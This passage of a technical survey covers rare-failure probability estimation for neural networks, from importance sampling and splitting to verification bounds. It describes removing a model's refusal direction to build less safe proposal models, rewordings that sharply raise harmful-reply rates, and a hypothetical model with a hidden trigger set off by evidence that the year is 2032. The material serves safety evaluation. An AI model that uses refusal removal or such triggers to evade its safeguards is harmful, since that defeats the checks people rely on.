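An input that is a thousand times more likely under $Q$ than under $D$ counts only a thousandth as much. The expected value of the average is therefore exactly $p$, as long as $Q$ can produce every input from $D$ that sets off the detector.

Suppose the input is 20 fair coin flips and the network gives the rare output only when all 20 bits are 1. Then $p = 2^{-20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the proposal makes each bit 1 with probability 0.9, a hit has probability $0.9^{20}$, about 12%, and its weight is $(0.5/0.9)^{20}$, about $7.8 \times 10^{-6}$. If 122 of 1,000 draws are hits, the estimate is $9.6 \times 10^{-7}$. The typical relative error with 1,000 draws is 8.5%, and random sampling would need about 145 million runs to match it.

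Suppose the network also gives the rare output when the first 17 bits are all 0. This raises $p$ to $8.6 \times 10^{-6}$, but the proposal produces 17 leading zeros with probability only $10^{-17}$, so a trillion draws would almost certainly miss these inputs. The estimate would stay near $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$, about a ninth of the true value, and nobody could detect the error from the recorded values. The method is still right on average, because a draw with 17 leading zeros would have a weight of more than a hundred billion.

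A nonnegative, unbiased estimate of $p$ is rarely far too high. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $20p$ with probability at most 5%, so one twentieth of the estimate is a 95% lower confidence bound on $p$. No similar limit applies to how often the estimate is far too low, so this method gives no upper bound on $p$.

A tester can limit the harm from a poor choice of $Q$ by drawing half of the inputs from $D$. No weight can then exceed 2, and the method needs at most about twice as many runs as random sampling. But 17 leading zeros would turn up only about once in 260,000 draws, so finding inputs that $Q$ overlooks takes no fewer runs than random sampling. No fast rule for choosing $Q$ can avoid this on every network unless NP is inside BPP, because on the networks built from formulas, a sampler that reliably found hits would also find satisfying assignments.

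### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs a score $s(x)$ that measures how close an input comes to causing the rare output. With levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, where reaching $L_K$ means a hit, and $L_0$ low enough that every input reaches it,

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr[\,s(x) \ge L_k \mid s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\,].$$

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The method works as follows:

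1. Draw a population of inputs from $D$ and compute their scores.
2. Record the share that reaches the next level, and discard the rest.
3. Copy survivors at random until the population is back to its original size.
4. Move each copy by a random walk that would sample from $D$ in the long run, but reject any step that falls below the current level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the last level, and multiply the recorded shares.

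In the coin example where only the all-ones input is a hit, suppose the score is the number of 1s before the first 0, and the levels are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Each factor is then 1/16, or 0.0625. With 1,000 inputs per level, the recorded shares might be 0.061, 0.066, 0.059, 0.064 and 0.063, whose product is $9.6 \times 10^{-7}$. If the random walk mixes well, the typical error is about 27%. Random sampling would need 14 million runs to reach the same error, while this method needs 5,000 plus the runs used by the random walk.

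Inputs with 17 leading zeros again cause errors. If they count as hits, they must get the top score of 20, but every other input that starts with a 0 scores 0, so no path of rising scores leads to them. About one starting population in 130 contains such an input. Its copies then usually survive every level and push the estimate to around $10^{-3}$, more than a hundred times too high. The other populations give about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is nine times too low. A tester who repeats the method ten times will usually get ten similar estimates that are all about nine times too low.

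### Single-token outputs in small transformers

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wu and Hilton compared methods on models small enough for brute force. The models were transformers, the usual design for language models, with one, two or four layers. Each model takes a random sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) as input and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. It outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input. $p$ is the probability that the model outputs one chosen target token.

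*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, describes tests on eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code that end in a colon, and unconnected English words. In all eight, each token is independent of the others. For each distribution, the researchers chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probability $p$ between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimate could use about as much computation as $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs of the model. The reference values came from $2^{32}$ runs. With 65,536 random inputs, the expected number of hits is 0.66 for a token with $p = 10^{-5}$ and 0.00007 for one with $p = 10^{-9}$.

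Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the token probabilities at each position separately. It multiplies a token's original probability by $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ estimates how much that token raises the target's logit on average and $T$ controls the strength of the change. It gets $s$ from gradients, which measure how the logit responds to small changes in the input.

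Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. It uses a random walk to draw inputs from a proposal distribution proportional to $D(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit. This distribution can favour combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot do. For example, the target may have the highest logit only when the last two tokens are the same.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits, on $n$ random inputs, without searching for inputs that produce the target. It splits each list of activations into a component along a direction that favours the target and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and QLD can calculate what fraction of them would produce the target without listing them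 all. The split makes the components and remainders uncorrelated, but QLD assumes they are also independent, which can bias the estimate.

The simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a normal distribution to the difference between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses that distribution to estimate the probability that the target's logit is the highest.

Both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving the same well-chosen estimate for every target. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, which ARC attributes to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens.

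Searching for hits can also be infeasible. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can in practice find an input that leads to a given output, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of $2^{-256}$ for that output. Wu and Hilton are interested in methods like QLD because of cases like this.

The ranking also depends on a correction that a tester could not make in practice. Many of the estimates were 0, which would have received an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate $x$ with $ax^c + b$ before scoring. They chose the three constants using the known probabilities of other target tokens, which a tester with a new model does not have.

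### How the score weighs errors

A score, or loss, turns the gap between an estimate $\hat p$ and the true $p$ into a penalty. Squared error is $(\hat p - p)^2$, and squared error of logarithms is $(\ln \hat p - \ln p)^2$. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced the shifted-power Bregman loss, which stays finite when the estimate is 0:

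$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The integral runs from the true probability to the estimate and adds up the distance from the true probability. Dividing by $(t+\varepsilon)^\alpha$ gives small probabilities more weight, so a larger $\alpha$ penalizes underestimates more heavily. At $\alpha = 1.5$, estimates of half and twice the true value incur almost the same loss. The small shift $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the factor in front of the integral keeps the loss from a twofold error about the same at every $p$. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$, the formula is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss.

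The table shows each loss for estimates that are twice the true value, half of it, or 0. The shifted-power loss uses the values of $\varepsilon$ from Parulekar and Liu's main comparisons, $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$ for $\alpha = 1.5$ and $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$ for $\alpha = 2$.

| Loss | True p | Twice p | Half of p | Estimate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
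| Squared error | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Squared error of logarithms | either | 0.48 | 0.48 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | either | 0.19 | 0.31 | infinite |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 3,377 |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 30 |
| Shifted-power, α = 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.19 | 0.31 | 30 million |
| Shifted-power, α = 2 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.19 | 0.31 | 3,022 |

Squared error penalizes an estimate of 0 as much as an estimate of $2p$. An error at $10^{-9}$ also counts a hundred million times less than the same relative error at $10^{-5}$, so an average over many targets barely reflects the rarest ones. The other losses depend entirely or almost entirely on the ratio between estimate and truth, except when the estimate is 0.

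The shifted-power penalty for an estimate of 0 depends strongly on $\varepsilon$. At $\alpha = 1.5$ and $p = 10^{-5}$, dividing $\varepsilon$ by four doubles the penalty. The score of a method that often returns 0 therefore depends partly on the evaluator's choice of $\varepsilon$. Parulekar and Liu varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude and found that the scores of such methods fell steeply as $\varepsilon$ grew, but the same method led over nearly the whole range.

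When the estimator is uncertain, the best estimate also depends on the loss. Suppose the evidence leaves $p = 10^{-5}$ and $p = 10^{-9}$ equally likely. The probability of a hit on the next run is then their average, about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. This average minimizes both the expected squared error and the expected Itakura–Saito loss. The expected squared error of logarithms is lowest at $10^{-7}$, which is 50 times smaller.

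Parulekar and Liu count this as a defect of the logarithmic loss, but their own loss has the same property at $\alpha = 1.5$. They show that the factor $p^{\alpha-2}$ does not change the best estimate when $p$ is known. But when $p$ is uncertain, the factor gives more weight to the smaller possible value, and the best estimate in this example is again $10^{-7}$. At $\alpha = 2$ the factor is 1 and the best estimate is the average.

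### Splitting in activation space

Multilevel splitting is hard to apply to text because changing one token can change a logit abruptly. Parulekar and Liu therefore apply the method to the activations near the end of the model, which vary continuously. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so an activation is a hit if its score is positive.

The method first records activations on 65,536 random inputs and transforms them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then models each coordinate as an independent Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The population has 2,000 members, and about 40% survive each level, so reaching a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 levels. Between levels, each member takes 900 random-walk steps, guided by the gradient of the fitted distribution.

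The method estimates a probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the distribution that real inputs produce. Some of the activations it uses may not correspond to any text.

Parulekar and Liu tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions, without correcting the estimates first. The table gives the average shifted-power loss, where lower is better.

| Model and loss | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | Splitting |
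|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers, α = 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, α = 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD now beats both importance-sampling methods, which reverses Wu and Hilton's ranking. One reason is that importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest targets, and these estimates now count in full. Another is that Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved its results.

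Splitting has the lowest loss at $\alpha = 1.5$, although its lead in the two-layer model is too small to mean much. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD has the lowest loss at every model size. The ranking changes because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, while splitting sometimes underestimates badly. The splitting estimates centre closer to the truth but vary more from target to target.

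A few bad underestimates can reverse a ranking of methods. Suppose, for example, that method A always gives 30 times the true value. Method B is off by a factor of two in 99 cases out of 100, equally often in each direction, but gives a thousandth of the true value in the remaining case.

| Average loss | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of logarithms | 11.6 | 0.95 |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5, ε = 0 | 7.3 | 0.83 |
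| Itakura–Saito | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The Itakura–Saito loss is 992 for a thousandfold underestimate but only 5.9 for a thousandfold overestimate. It grows in proportion to the error factor for underestimates but only with the factor's logarithm for overestimates. Method B's single bad case therefore outweighs its 99 good ones. Similarly, in the two-layer model at $\alpha = 2$, the hexadecimal inputs account for more than 90% of splitting's average loss. Which ranking matters depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse for the decision being made.

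The severe underestimates were hard to detect from the runs themselves. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimates five times for 264 targets and found that differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the error. The random walks' acceptance rates were also normal in runs whose estimates were far too low. The main cause appears to be a poor fit in the tails of the activation distribution. In a test with 12 hexadecimal targets, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a normal distribution, compared with 8% with the chosen Student-t distribution.

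Which method does better also depends on how rare the targets are. At $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting beat QLD at all three model sizes for targets with fewer than 2,000 hits in the reference sample ($p$ below about $5 \times 10^{-7}$). For more common targets, QLD was better in the two- and four-layer models.

Splitting also requires a lot of computation. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. Splitting used more than 100 times as many arithmetic operations as ITGIS. If ITGIS used its full budget of about 65,000 model runs, splitting used the equivalent of roughly 8 million runs per target, or 2 billion for all 256 targets. Brute force needed 4.3 billion runs to get reference values for every target at once, so splitting for all the targets saved only about half of the arithmetic on this benchmark.

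### Harmful replies to a fixed query

Single tokens are convenient to test, but developers worry about whole replies. Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) estimate the probability that a model's randomly sampled reply to a fixed query is harmful. They tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. A separate language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

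They first compared a single reply, in which the model always picks its most likely token, with 10,000 random replies to the same query.

| Model | Queries with a harmful single reply | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

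The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit for 63% of queries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors, and more efficient sampling does not remove these errors.

The proposal in their importance sampler is a less safe version of the same model. To make it, they take the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless queries, which gives a direction associated with refusing. They then remove part of each activation along that direction as the model generates text, so that it refuses less often. The weight of a harmful reply is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

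These weights can vary enormously because each is a product over all the tokens in a reply. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. To keep the models close, Angell and colleagues can mix the altered model's token probabilities with those of the original, and they can switch to the original after a certain number of tokens. Tokens after the switch don't affect the weight because their probabilities are the same in both models.

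Mixing token by token guarantees that the proposal can produce any reply the original model can, but it does not prevent huge weights. If the original model has a 10% share, the ratio at each token can be as large as 10, so the upper limit on the weight of a 200-token reply is $10^{200}$. The safeguard described earlier, which draws some complete inputs from $D$, would limit that weight to 10 at the same share.

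Angell and colleagues search on a tenth of the queries to choose how strongly to alter the model, how much to mix and when to switch, then use the same settings for every query. Importance sampling matched the results of brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimates of probabilities around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts in reply to harmless queries. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as random sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

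Their score is the average logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the brute-force value from 10,000 samples. It excludes every query for which brute force found no harmful reply, which is 82% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B. It also raises any estimate below $10^{-6}$ to that value.

This selection distorts the comparison for the rarest replies. A query with $p = 10^{-5}$ has about a 10% chance of producing a hit in 10,000 samples, and it is dropped if it produces none. If it does produce a hit, the brute-force value is usually $10^{-4}$, so a correct estimate looks ten times too low. The reported accuracy is therefore most reliable for probabilities well above $10^{-4}$.

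Small changes in wording can matter more than the estimation error. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 versions of each query with roughly the same meaning. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ for the original wording to 0.19 for the worst version. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. In a subset of 100 queries, with 100 replies sampled per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of the original queries and 61% of their worst versions.

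### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also use a less safe model, but avoid weights. They study Qwen 3 4B and a version without its refusal direction. A rollout is one complete reply. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, creates a series of models between the two by mixing their logits:

$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{less safe}}.$$

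Here $\alpha$ is the position on the path, not the parameter of the shifted-power loss. At $\alpha = 1$ the mixture is the original model. The method has three steps:

1. Starting at $\alpha = 0.95$, lower $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05, with 10 rollouts at each value, until the model complies with the harmful request at least half the time.
2. Go back towards $\alpha = 1$ with 13 to 100 rollouts at each value, and stop when none of them complies.
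3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to $\alpha = 1$.

For example, if the model complies 20% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 2% at $\alpha = 0.6$, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.1 increase in $\alpha$. Extending the line to $\alpha = 1$ gives a rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

Long extrapolations magnify small errors. With 100 rollouts per value, 2% means two compliant replies. One more would raise the final estimate to $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, nearly eight times as high. The real method fits more points, which reduces this effect, but it also relies on the line staying straight beyond the measured range. Pernice and Aranguri observed a nearly straight line in their experiments and warn that this may not hold in other settings. Unlike importance sampling, the method is biased, so it can systematically overestimate or underestimate the probability.

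Logit Path Extrapolation was tested on prompts from the HarmBench benchmark with which Qwen never complied in 100 rollouts. The prompts were split into two groups by whether Qwen complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random prompt from the group with some compliance gets a higher estimate than a random prompt from the group with none. Logit Path Extrapolation matched the AUROC of random sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

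AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying all of them by a thousand would leave it unchanged. The result therefore shows that the method finds the riskier prompts efficiently, but not that its probabilities are accurate. This means the 30-fold saving is not directly comparable with the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues found, which concerns the size of the estimates.

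Logit Path Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in the same test. But the importance sampler drew every reply from the version of the model without the refusal direction, whereas Angell and colleagues had adjusted their proposal to stay close to the original model. A better proposal might have narrowed the gap.

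## Which guarantee each safety decision needs

A method can rank prompts correctly by risk and still get their probabilities wrong by a factor of a thousand. Whether that matters depends on the decision. The table lists five decisions, the weakest guarantee that is enough for each, and roughly how much random sampling that guarantee requires at 95% confidence.

| Decision | Weakest sufficient guarantee | Runs needed |
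|---|---|---|
| Accept a network only if p is at most τ | Upper bound of τ | 3/τ, if no hits occur |
| Predict the failures in K uses, to within 50% plus a further a failures | Mixed guarantee with floor a/K | 20K/a |
| Accept a network although its inputs may become up to W times likelier | Upper bound of τ/W | 3W/τ, if no hits occur |
| Pick the safer of two models that differ at least fourfold | Relative accuracy at the scale of the worse model | 12/p for each model, where p is the worse model's probability |
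| Accept a network only if the risk in a rare situation is at most τ | Upper bound of τ on a conditional probability | 3/(τq), where q is the situation's probability |

### Accepting or rejecting a network

If the threshold is one in a million, networks with $p = 10^{-10}$ and $p = 10^{-20}$ both pass, so the decision doesn't require telling them apart. An upper bound is enough, and 3 million clean runs provide one. Estimating $10^{-10}$ to within 50% would take about 590 billion runs.

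An upper bound protects only against accepting a bad network. A method that always reports a bound of 1 is never wrong, but it rejects every network. Sampling can also reject good networks. A network with half the permitted failure probability gets through 3 million runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and a network with a tenth of the permitted probability does so 74% of the time. A developer who wants good networks to pass reliably needs the two-sided threshold test, which takes about 16 times as many runs.

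PROVERO, the threshold-testing tool from Baluta and colleagues, starts with wide intervals on either side of the threshold, for example by testing whether $p$ is near 0 or above the threshold. It then halves the intervals until a test is conclusive. In the example with a threshold of 0.1 and a gap of 0.001, if the true probability is 0.3, it needs 4,246 runs instead of 55 million.

That saving helps mostly with rejections. If the threshold $\tau$ is $10^{-9}$ and a network fails once in a hundred runs, a few hundred runs are enough to reject it. To accept a network, PROVERO must still rule out probabilities just above the threshold, and even its shortest test for that takes $2\ln(1/\delta)/\tau$ runs, or 6 billion at 95% confidence.

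### Predicting the number of failures

A network used $K$ times fails $Kp$ times on average, so any error in $p$ is multiplied by $K$. Earlier, 18,400 runs were enough for an additive error of 0.01. If none of those runs fails, the rule of three gives a much tighter upper bound on $p$, about 0.00016. At a billion uses a day, that bound still allows about 160,000 failures a day.

A mixed guarantee suits this decision because the developer can set the floor according to how many failures would not matter. If an error of ten failures a day is unimportant, the floor is $10/K$, or $10^{-8}$. Predicting the number of daily failures to within 50% plus ten then takes about 2 billion test runs, or two days' traffic.

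For a catastrophic output, the developer cares about the chance of even one failure. That chance is at most $Kp$, whether or not the uses are independent. Keeping this bound to 1% requires $p \le 1/(100K)$. By the rule of three, showing that $p$ is this small takes $300K$ clean runs, or 300 for every use covered. One day of a billion uses would need 300 billion clean runs.

### Inputs that change after release

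Suppose that $D$ is the test distribution and $D'$ is what users actually send. If no input is more than $W$ times likelier under $D'$ than under $D$, then

$$p' = \sum_{x \text{ bad}} D'(x) \;\le\; W \sum_{x \text{ bad}} D(x) = Wp,$$

where the bad inputs are those that set off the detector. The two sides are equal if every bad input becomes exactly $W$ times likelier. To keep $p'$ below $\tau$, the tester must therefore show that $p$ is below $\tau/W$. With a threshold of one in a million and $W = 1{,}000$, the required number of clean runs rises from 3 million to 3 billion.

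For text, $W$ can be very large. If each word of a 100-word prompt can become twice as likely given the words before it, $W$ can reach $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. If users can send anything that $D$ never produces, $W$ is infinite. A looser version lets a share $s$ of the new inputs exceed the limit, which gives $p' \le Wp + s$. But $s$ must then be well below $\tau$, and someone has to know before release that it is.

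*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives shifts like these as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities. In its example, a model behaves well until its input contains convincing evidence that the year is 2032. Testers cannot write a convincing newspaper from 2032 because they do not know who will be president, but they can randomise the name and other details so that a few of the resulting documents happen to look right.

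If a test document must get three details right and each guess is right once in a thousand tries, only one test document in a billion triggers the behaviour. In 2032, however, nearly every document does. Hilton hopes an estimator could find the three internal checks and determine what happens when all three succeed, without anyone producing a convincing document.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this approach could miss a model that misbehaves only on an input its testers cannot generate even by luck, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone may later solve. Spreading the test distribution over all possible inputs would include that solution, but its probability would be so small that detecting the misbehavior would require an extremely precise estimate.

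### Choosing between models

Suppose model A fails once in a billion runs and model B once in ten million. Estimates with an additive error of $10^{-4}$ cannot show which is safer. A simple comparison can: run each model $N$ times and pick the one with fewer hits. If B's probability $p_B$ is at least four times A's, the chance that A has as many hits as B is at most

$$e^{-N(\sqrt{p_B} - \sqrt{p_A})^2} \le e^{-Np_B/4}.$$

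So $12/p_B$ runs of each model, or 120 million here, are enough for 95% confidence. The tester only needs to establish that A fails less often than B, not how often A fails.

Picking the lower of two probabilities is hard in the worst case, even when they differ at least fourfold. A network that accepts only if $n + 2$ coin flips all come up 1 has probability $2^{-(n+2)}$. The network built from a formula with $n$ variables has probability 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least four times the coin network's probability if it is satisfiable. A fast method that always picked the lower probability in such cases would therefore decide satisfiability.

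Training also requires relative accuracy. Hilton suggests using the estimates to select models without the hidden trigger. If the estimates have a floor, every model whose true probability is below it looks equally good, so selection cannot favour the safer ones among them.

The estimates can still be crude. The Alignment Research Center argues that harmful plans are too complex for a benign model to produce by accident, so a model that sometimes chooses to cause harm should do so far more often than a benign one. If the probabilities were $10^{-12}$ for the harmful model and $10^{-40}$ for the benign one, estimates that were each off by a factor of a million would still put them in the right order.

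Selection also makes rare errors more dangerous. An estimator might be accurate for 99% of networks but report a thousandth of the true value for the rest. A developer who trains 100 similar models and keeps the one with the lowest estimate has a 63% chance of training at least one model with this error, and will probably keep such a model because its estimate is too low. If the errors come from unlucky sampling, dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates solves the problem with little extra computation. Repeating the estimate does not help if the errors come from the network itself.

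### Risk in a rare situation

To accept a network because it is safe in a situation $e$, a tester needs an upper bound on $\Pr[h \mid e]$, where $h$ is the harm. An upper bound on $\Pr[h, e]$ is enough only if the tester also has a lower bound on $\Pr[e]$.

In the earlier example, an agent acquires administrator rights once in ten million runs. Showing that it misuses them at most 1% of the time takes 300 runs in which it acquires the rights and doesn't misuse them, or about 3 billion runs in total. If giving the agent the rights at the start is a fair substitute for waiting until it acquires them, 300 runs are enough.

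Common situations are much easier to handle. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, verify a fairness rule for networks that make decisions such as hiring. The rule requires a disadvantaged group's chance of a "yes" to be at least a set fraction, often 0.8, of an advantaged group's chance. Their program puts upper and lower bounds on the four probabilities involved, then combines them into bounds on the ratio of the two groups' chances. This works if both groups are large. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, bounds 0.02 apart would give no information about its chance of a "yes".

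### Asking only for upper bounds

Three of the five decisions need only an upper bound, so one possible response to the hardness results is to seek only bounds instead of estimates. A bound that is too high can lead us to reject a good network, but never to accept a bad one.

Making the bound tight is hard. Suppose a fast method always returned a valid bound $u$, and that $u$ was low enough to prove $p = 0$ whenever that was true. With $n$ random bits, this means $u < 2^{-n}$ for every network with $p = 0$. On a network built from a formula, $u$ would be that low exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the method would decide satisfiability and P would equal NP.

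Even if the developer spent years looking for the bound, there might be no proof of it that a regulator could check quickly. This follows from a different conjecture, that NP and coNP are not the same class. If every network with $p = 0$ had a short, quickly checkable proof of that fact, so would every unsatisfiable formula. Satisfiability would then belong to coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a proof. Because every problem in NP translates into satisfiability, NP and coNP would be the same class.

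Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, then in any system of checkable proofs, some networks never set off the detector but have no reasonably short proof of this, so faster computers would not help find one.

It is also hard to guarantee that the bound exceeds the truth by no more than a fixed factor. If $u$ always lay between $p$ and $cp$, it would be an estimate of $p$ within a factor $c$, and the padded networks described earlier show that such estimates are hard even when $p$ is never zero.

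Adding random noise to the weights does not remove the difficulty either, as Soltanalian showed for exact verification. In that proof, a verifier that was fast on average would decide satisfiability with an error of just over 2%. Almost all of that error comes from cutting off slow runs and simulating the noise on a computer. The noise itself changes the right answer with probability at most $e^{-8}$, or about one in 3,000.

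For a particular network, a developer can still compute a bound that is always valid but sometimes too loose to be useful. If the bound is too high, the developer can change the network or try a better method. Sampling also remains available for a fixed floor, with a small chance that the resulting bound is wrong.

### Bounds that hold with certainty

Several verification programs produce bounds of this kind. Their basic tool is interval arithmetic, which takes a range for every input and computes a range for each unit in turn, ending with the output. These ranges always contain the true values, but they can be too wide because the method doesn't account for how units depend on each other. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, even though it is always 0. Splitting the range of $x$ in half and applying the method to each half narrows the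 result to between −0.5 and 0.5.

Branch and bound applies this to boxes of inputs and splits any box whose output range is partly safe and partly unsafe. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on $p$, and 1 minus the total for the safe boxes is an upper bound. Marzari and colleagues' exact counting method splits the inputs in a similar way, but branch and bound can stop early and still give valid bounds. Boetius and colleagues' program took an average of 21 seconds on a set of aircraft-collision problems on which an older program took 33 minutes.

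In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the splits by sampling near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of small collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. The unsafe output was advice that the aircraft was clear of conflict.

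For nine of these networks, the upper and lower bounds on $p$ were between 0.015 and 0.076 apart. The tightest bounds were 0 and 0.0153. They hold with certainty, but the upper bound is 15 million times too high to certify a probability of $10^{-9}$. About 200 random runs without a failure would give the same upper bound with 95% confidence.

The bounds are loose partly because the program limited the number of splits. It stopped once every undecided box had a probability of at most $10^{-5}$, so a width of 0.0153 means that at least 1,500 such boxes were left. More inputs make the problem worse, because there are more directions to split in. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between the bounds ranged from 0.08 to 0.65.

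Networks that process images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on whether a ReLU unit is on or off instead of splitting the input. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and no looseness remains. The paper proves that the method always reaches the right answer eventually, which is consistent with NP-hardness because the number of cases can grow exponentially. To save time, the experiments estimate each case's probability by sampling, so the reported answers hold with high confidence rather than certainty.

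Their experiments tested whether a classifier keeps its answer with probability at least 0.95 when noise is added to an image, so a network could pass with $p$ as high as 5%. With two minutes per problem, the better of their program's two versions settled every case for a handwritten-digit network with two layers of 256 units, and 57% of cases for one with ten layers of 1,024 units. On ACAS Xu, it settled 48% of the cases, while the program by Boetius and colleagues, which splits the inputs, settled 92%.

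PROVERO handles much larger networks because it only runs them. Baluta and colleagues applied it to image classifiers with up to 50 million hidden units, with the threshold and the gap both set to 0.001. A "yes" therefore shows, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.2% of the slightly altered versions of an image change the classifier's answer. If a model were used a billion times a day, a 0.2% rate of catastrophic outputs would mean 2 million failures a day.

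### Relative guarantees for small networks

Relative guarantees have so far required a satisfiability solver. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), Baluta, Shen and colleagues present an earlier tool, NPAQ, which translates a network and a property into a logical formula and approximately counts the formula's satisfying assignments, with a relative guarantee. They prove that each bad input is still counted exactly once, even though the translation adds many helper variables.

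NPAQ works on binarized networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1 and whose units output one of two values. The networks in the tests had one to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 units. NPAQ finished 97% of the 1,056 formulas within the limit of 24 hours each. Its running time, unlike that of sampling, did not depend on the number of bad inputs. The hardness result for relative error also covers binarized networks, so NPAQ relies on the solver being fast enough on the formulas that arise in practice.

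These counts are useful for comparing models. Baluta, Shen and colleagues tested two forms of adversarial training, which is meant to make a network resist small malicious changes to its input. The networks trained this way had more bad inputs near the test images than ordinary networks did.

*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) made the approach faster by building the behaviour of binarized units directly into the solver. The solver also writes a proof that a separate, formally verified program can check. In tests that required counts within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% confidence, and allowed up to 5,000 seconds per query, the new system produced certified counts for 86% of the queries, compared with 4% for the older translation into formulas.

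In 125 of their test cases, no input was bad, so $p$ was exactly 0. The solver proved this every time, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the time limit. If NP and coNP differ, short proofs cannot exist for all such networks, but they did exist for nearly all of these. The separate checking also exposed a bug in the solver that ordinary testing had missed. Yang and colleagues note that programs in the annual neural-network verification competition have repeatedly given wrong answers.

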